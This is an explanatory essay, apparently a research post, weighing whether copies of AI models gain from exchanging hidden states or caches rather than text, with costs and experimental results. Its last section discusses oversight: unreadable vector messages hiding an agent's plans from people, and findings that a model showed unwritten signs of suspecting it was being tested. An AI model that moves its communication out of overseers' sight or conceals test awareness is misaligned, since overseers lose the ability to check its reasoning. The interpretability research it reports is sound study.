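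Rossi and colleagues sent one vector per position, but they point out that they could send token IDs instead for the positions taken from the articles, which made the whole message 75 times smaller. Apart from the latent steps, such a message is a set of excerpts, so its advantage over a written report may come largely from quoting the articles instead of summarising them.

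## What would hidden-state messages add for copies of one model?

If two copies of a model can read the same text, a hidden-state message saves time but adds no information. It can add information when the receiver would otherwise get only a short summary, or when the two models have different weights.

The forum post *Mindmeld* argues that the gain would be enormous. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second in any language, while AIs could send each other activation vectors over fibre-optic cables that carry up to 10 terabits per second. The post suggests that AIs left alone would tend to merge into one mind. It also calls the cable figure a wild overestimate, because processing limits probably keep the rate nearer to megabits per second and vectors may not transfer well between models.

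AIs can communicate faster than speech using text alone. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) found that Qwen3-4B took 14.7 seconds to read 3,774 tokens on a laptop chip. At about 3 bits per token, that is 770 bits per second, or 20 times the rate of speech. So comparing vectors with speech doesn't show what they would add to text.

### 22 kilobytes or 1.4 gigabytes

Suppose one copy of Gemma 3-4B has read 10,000 tokens and another copy needs the same context. A token number takes at most 18 bits, and a cache entry takes 139,264 bytes:

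text: 10,000 × 18 / 8 = 22,500 bytes, or about 22 kilobytes

cache: 10,000 × 139,264 = 1.39 billion bytes, or about 1.4 gigabytes

The cache is 62,000 times as large as the text. Most of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens, so software could drop their older entries, but the other five layers would still need 205 megabytes. Over a Wi-Fi link of 300 megabits per second, the text would take less than a millisecond to send, and the full cache would take 37 seconds.

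But the second copy can compute the whole cache from the text. When Zhang had Qwen3-4B continue from a saved cache, it wrote the same 24 tokens as when it read the text from scratch.

### The receiver already has the text

Here the cache only saves the receiver from having to read the context itself. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes the waste when *k* agents each read the same context. If one reading takes time T, *k* readings take *k* × T in total. With a shared cache, the total is T plus the much shorter time each agent needs to load the result.

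Zhang compared the time to read a text with the time for one further step from a cache already in memory:

| Length of text (tokens) | Reading the text (s) | One step from the cache (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0.67 | 0.078 | 8.6 |
| 945 | 2.65 | 0.122 | 21.7 |
| 3,774 | 14.71 | 0.296 | 49.7 |

The ratio grows with length because every token attends to all earlier ones, so part of the compute needed to process a text rises with the square of its length. AI companies already reuse caches on their own servers and typically charge a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed. Copies that run in the same data centre can share a cache this way without sending each other anything.

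Liu lists the savings from two more specialised systems. One, for small devices, keeps each agent's cache on disk, which avoids about 16 seconds of rereading per agent and produces the first token up to 136 times sooner. The other reuses the cache that a sender built while writing its message, which cuts the wait for the receiver's first token by a factor of up to 4.7.

### Only the sender has the text

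If the sender can forward the whole text, the receiver can again rebuild the cache. Sending the cache is faster only if the transfer takes less time than the receiver would need to read the text. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) analyses this trade-off for agents on a wireless network.

Zhang's longest text has a cache of 557 megabytes. At 300 megabits per second, sending it would take 14.9 seconds, about as long as the laptop needs to read the text. A faster chip would read the text sooner, so sending the cache would save time only over a faster link. The link between chips in a data centre can carry 450 gigabytes per second and would transfer the cache in about a millisecond.

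Sending the cache over the internet usually isn't worth the cost. Zhang estimates that sending this one would cost 4.9 cents at common cloud prices, 2.6 times the price of having the model read the text. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers would halve the transfer cost, but sending it would still cost more than reading. The 8-bit cache also changed the output in a small test, where only 16 of 32 tokens matched. Stronger compression, such as the twentyfold reduction that KVTC achieved, would make the transfer cheaper than reading but would not preserve an exact match either.

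Hidden-state vectors are more useful to a copy when the sender reasons in latent steps instead of written tokens. The copy can read a thousand written tokens in parallel, but it would have to repeat a thousand latent steps one at a time, because each step needs the vector from the one before. With the sender's vectors, it could skip those thousand forward passes.

### What the reported speed-ups compare

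Two papers report that latent messages cut the time to the receiver's first token by factors of 8.5 and 12.2 compared with text. In both comparisons, the sender had to write a new message.

In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) gave two copies of Qwen3-0.6B five paragraphs each. The receiver had to answer a question that needed one paragraph from each set. The sender either wrote up to 200 tokens or used a trained adapter to condense its cache into a fixed-size summary.

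In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. These models aren't copies, but they read the same question and their caches have the same shape. Khare blended the two caches by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers. In the text version, the larger model wrote a one-sentence hint.

| Test | What the receiver got | First token (ms) | Whole answer (ms) |
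|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Cache Flow* | written message | 410 | 502 |
| *Latent Cache Flow* | latent summary | 48 | 94 |
| *Latent Cache Flow* | all ten paragraphs as text | 18 | 117 |
| Khare, ARC-Challenge | written hint | 1,469 | 3,916 |
| Khare, ARC-Challenge | blended cache | 121 | 2,560 |
| Khare, ARC-Challenge | nothing | 79 | 2,519 |

For the whole answer, the speed-ups shrink to 5.3 and 1.5. The third row of the table, which matters most for copies, shows that a receiver given the original paragraphs started its answer sooner than one given either kind of message. Reading existing text is fast, while writing is slow because each new token takes a forward pass.

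The receiver in *Latent Cache Flow* was also more accurate with the latent summary, matching the reference answer exactly in 25.3% of cases, compared with 20.5% with the written message and 16.8% with all ten paragraphs. The summary can't contain more information about the question than the ten paragraphs do. Training probably explains part of the lead, because *Latent Cache Flow* trained the adapter on questions from the same dataset, while the receiver that read text had no such training.

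In Khare's experiment, the best blend scored 91.7% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 90.2% for the written hint. When the smaller model was the sender, the hint did better than the blend on all four tests.

### A summary or the full state

A sender often can't pass on everything. In Rossi and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia articles, three senders read at least 120,000 tokens between them. Their full caches would have left Qwen3-8B without enough room to answer even one question. The full text would have taken up just as much room, because each token occupies one position in the receiver's context whether it arrives as text or as a cache entry.

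A summary has to leave things out. If a sender condenses 10,000 tokens into 200, the summary can hold at most 2% as many bits as the original text. One question in the experiment asks for the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. An agent that summarised the article on Montana without knowing this question might well omit the state's highest elevation.

Even when the senders knew the question, their reports left out some of what the receiver needed. By the researchers' measure, the reports preserved 85% to 91% of the evidence, while messages made of selected positions preserved 92% to 96%. Across four model families, selecting positions raised accuracy by 7 to 21 points and made answers 1.3 to 8 times faster to produce.

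The gap was similar when four agents in a row each read part of a long document and passed a message to the next. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 39% with written messages and 54% with selected positions.

When the researchers selected positions using an unrelated question about a business loan, accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. But the sender could also transmit the chosen passages as token numbers, so a summary's omissions are a reason to quote more of the source rather than evidence that text is too narrow a channel.

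A full cache would also help if the receiver later needed information that nobody had foreseen. The full text would help in the same way at a tiny fraction of the size, as would letting the receiver ask the sender a second question.

### Models with different weights

A receiver with different weights can't rebuild the sender's cache from the text. A latent message could also give that receiver results it couldn't work out from the text alone.

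Sharing hidden states between two different models is hard because they represent the same content differently. Khare tried replacing the receiver's cache with the sender's, without translating it. Qwen3-4B still scored 83% on ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B's cache, compared with 87% with its own. But Qwen3-8B scored only 39% with Qwen3-4B's cache, down from 91% with its own. Two smaller models did no better than guessing with each other's caches.

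Copies of one model don't need trained translators between them, even if there are ten thousand copies. Ten different models would need 90 translators if every pair needed its own in each direction. Wu and colleagues showed with Draft-KV that a trained channel can be very effective, but they didn't compare it with an equally trained text channel.

Copies can end up in this situation if each is trained further on its own work. Khare describes an earlier system, DroidSpeak, that shares caches between differently trained versions of one base model and recomputes only the layers where reusing the cache degrades the output most.

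### Could trained vectors carry much more?

*AI 2027* discusses vectors that future models learn during training to use, which could do more than today's caches. In the scenario, the AI's long-term memory is a bundle of vectors, and agents that work for the same company or in the same type of job share some memory banks. *AI 2027* compares a model that reasons in text to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing notes to follow what is going on. It predicted that better techniques would make such vectors much more worthwhile by April 2027.

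The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* builds on the scenario. It estimates that a forward pass computes about 10,000 bits, of which only the 17 bits in the token are kept. According to a footnote, the KV cache doesn't change this, because a model would have the same thoughts without it, only more slowly.

That is true, but it weakens the post's argument. A model without a cache would recompute the earlier vectors and attend to them. So with or without a cache, the token limits only what upper layers can pass back to lower ones.

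The post proposes that each forward pass produce several English tokens. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* makes a similar proposal and guesses that the best amount of text per vector is quite small. If so, a few more tokens per step would remove most of the bottleneck.

Measured capacities are consistent with both views. One token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a thousand times that is about 17,000 bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single input vector found by search stored 5,605 bits, while vectors from trained encoders held roughly 90 bits of text. Wider models and better training could raise both numbers. A vector that packed 30 tokens into one position would also let a receiver take in more text than its context normally allows, which an ordinary cache can't do.

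But nobody has yet shown a thousandfold gain in the information a receiver can use. *What is neuralese?*, a more recent introduction to the subject, describes the benefits as theoretical and says they "have not yet been realized".

### What people can still read

When agents write to each other in text, people can read the messages to find out where a mistake began or whether an agent is planning something it shouldn't. In *AI 2027*, researchers lose this ability and have to ask the model to translate its own thoughts. Later, even the older AI that supervises the newest model can't understand the newer model's vectors.

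How well people can follow hidden-state messages depends on where the vectors come from. If a copy sends the cache for a known text, people can keep the text and rerun the model on it to check that the cache matches. If the vectors come from latent steps, people can rerun those too, but that only confirms the numbers and doesn't explain what they mean.

Researchers have made some progress in translating hidden states into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models at Anthropic. The first model receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training rewards the first model when the second gets close, as measured by

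variance explained = 1 − average squared error / variance of the hidden states

The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, on a scale where always guessing the average hidden state scores 0 and reproducing the actual hidden state exactly scores 1.

The descriptions can reveal plans that a model hasn't written down. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

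They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote down any suspicion.

However, the descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

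*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a high score doesn't show that a description is true, because the score compares vectors, not claims. In some early runs at Anthropic, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. The missing 20% to 40% of the variance could also include something important.

Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about hidden states, let people ask about a specific concern. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% and that the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present in the hidden states even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

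Translating a long message would also produce too much text for a person to read. The description in the rhyme example takes about 200 words to cover one position at one layer. At that length, describing a 10,000-position message at a single layer would take two million words.
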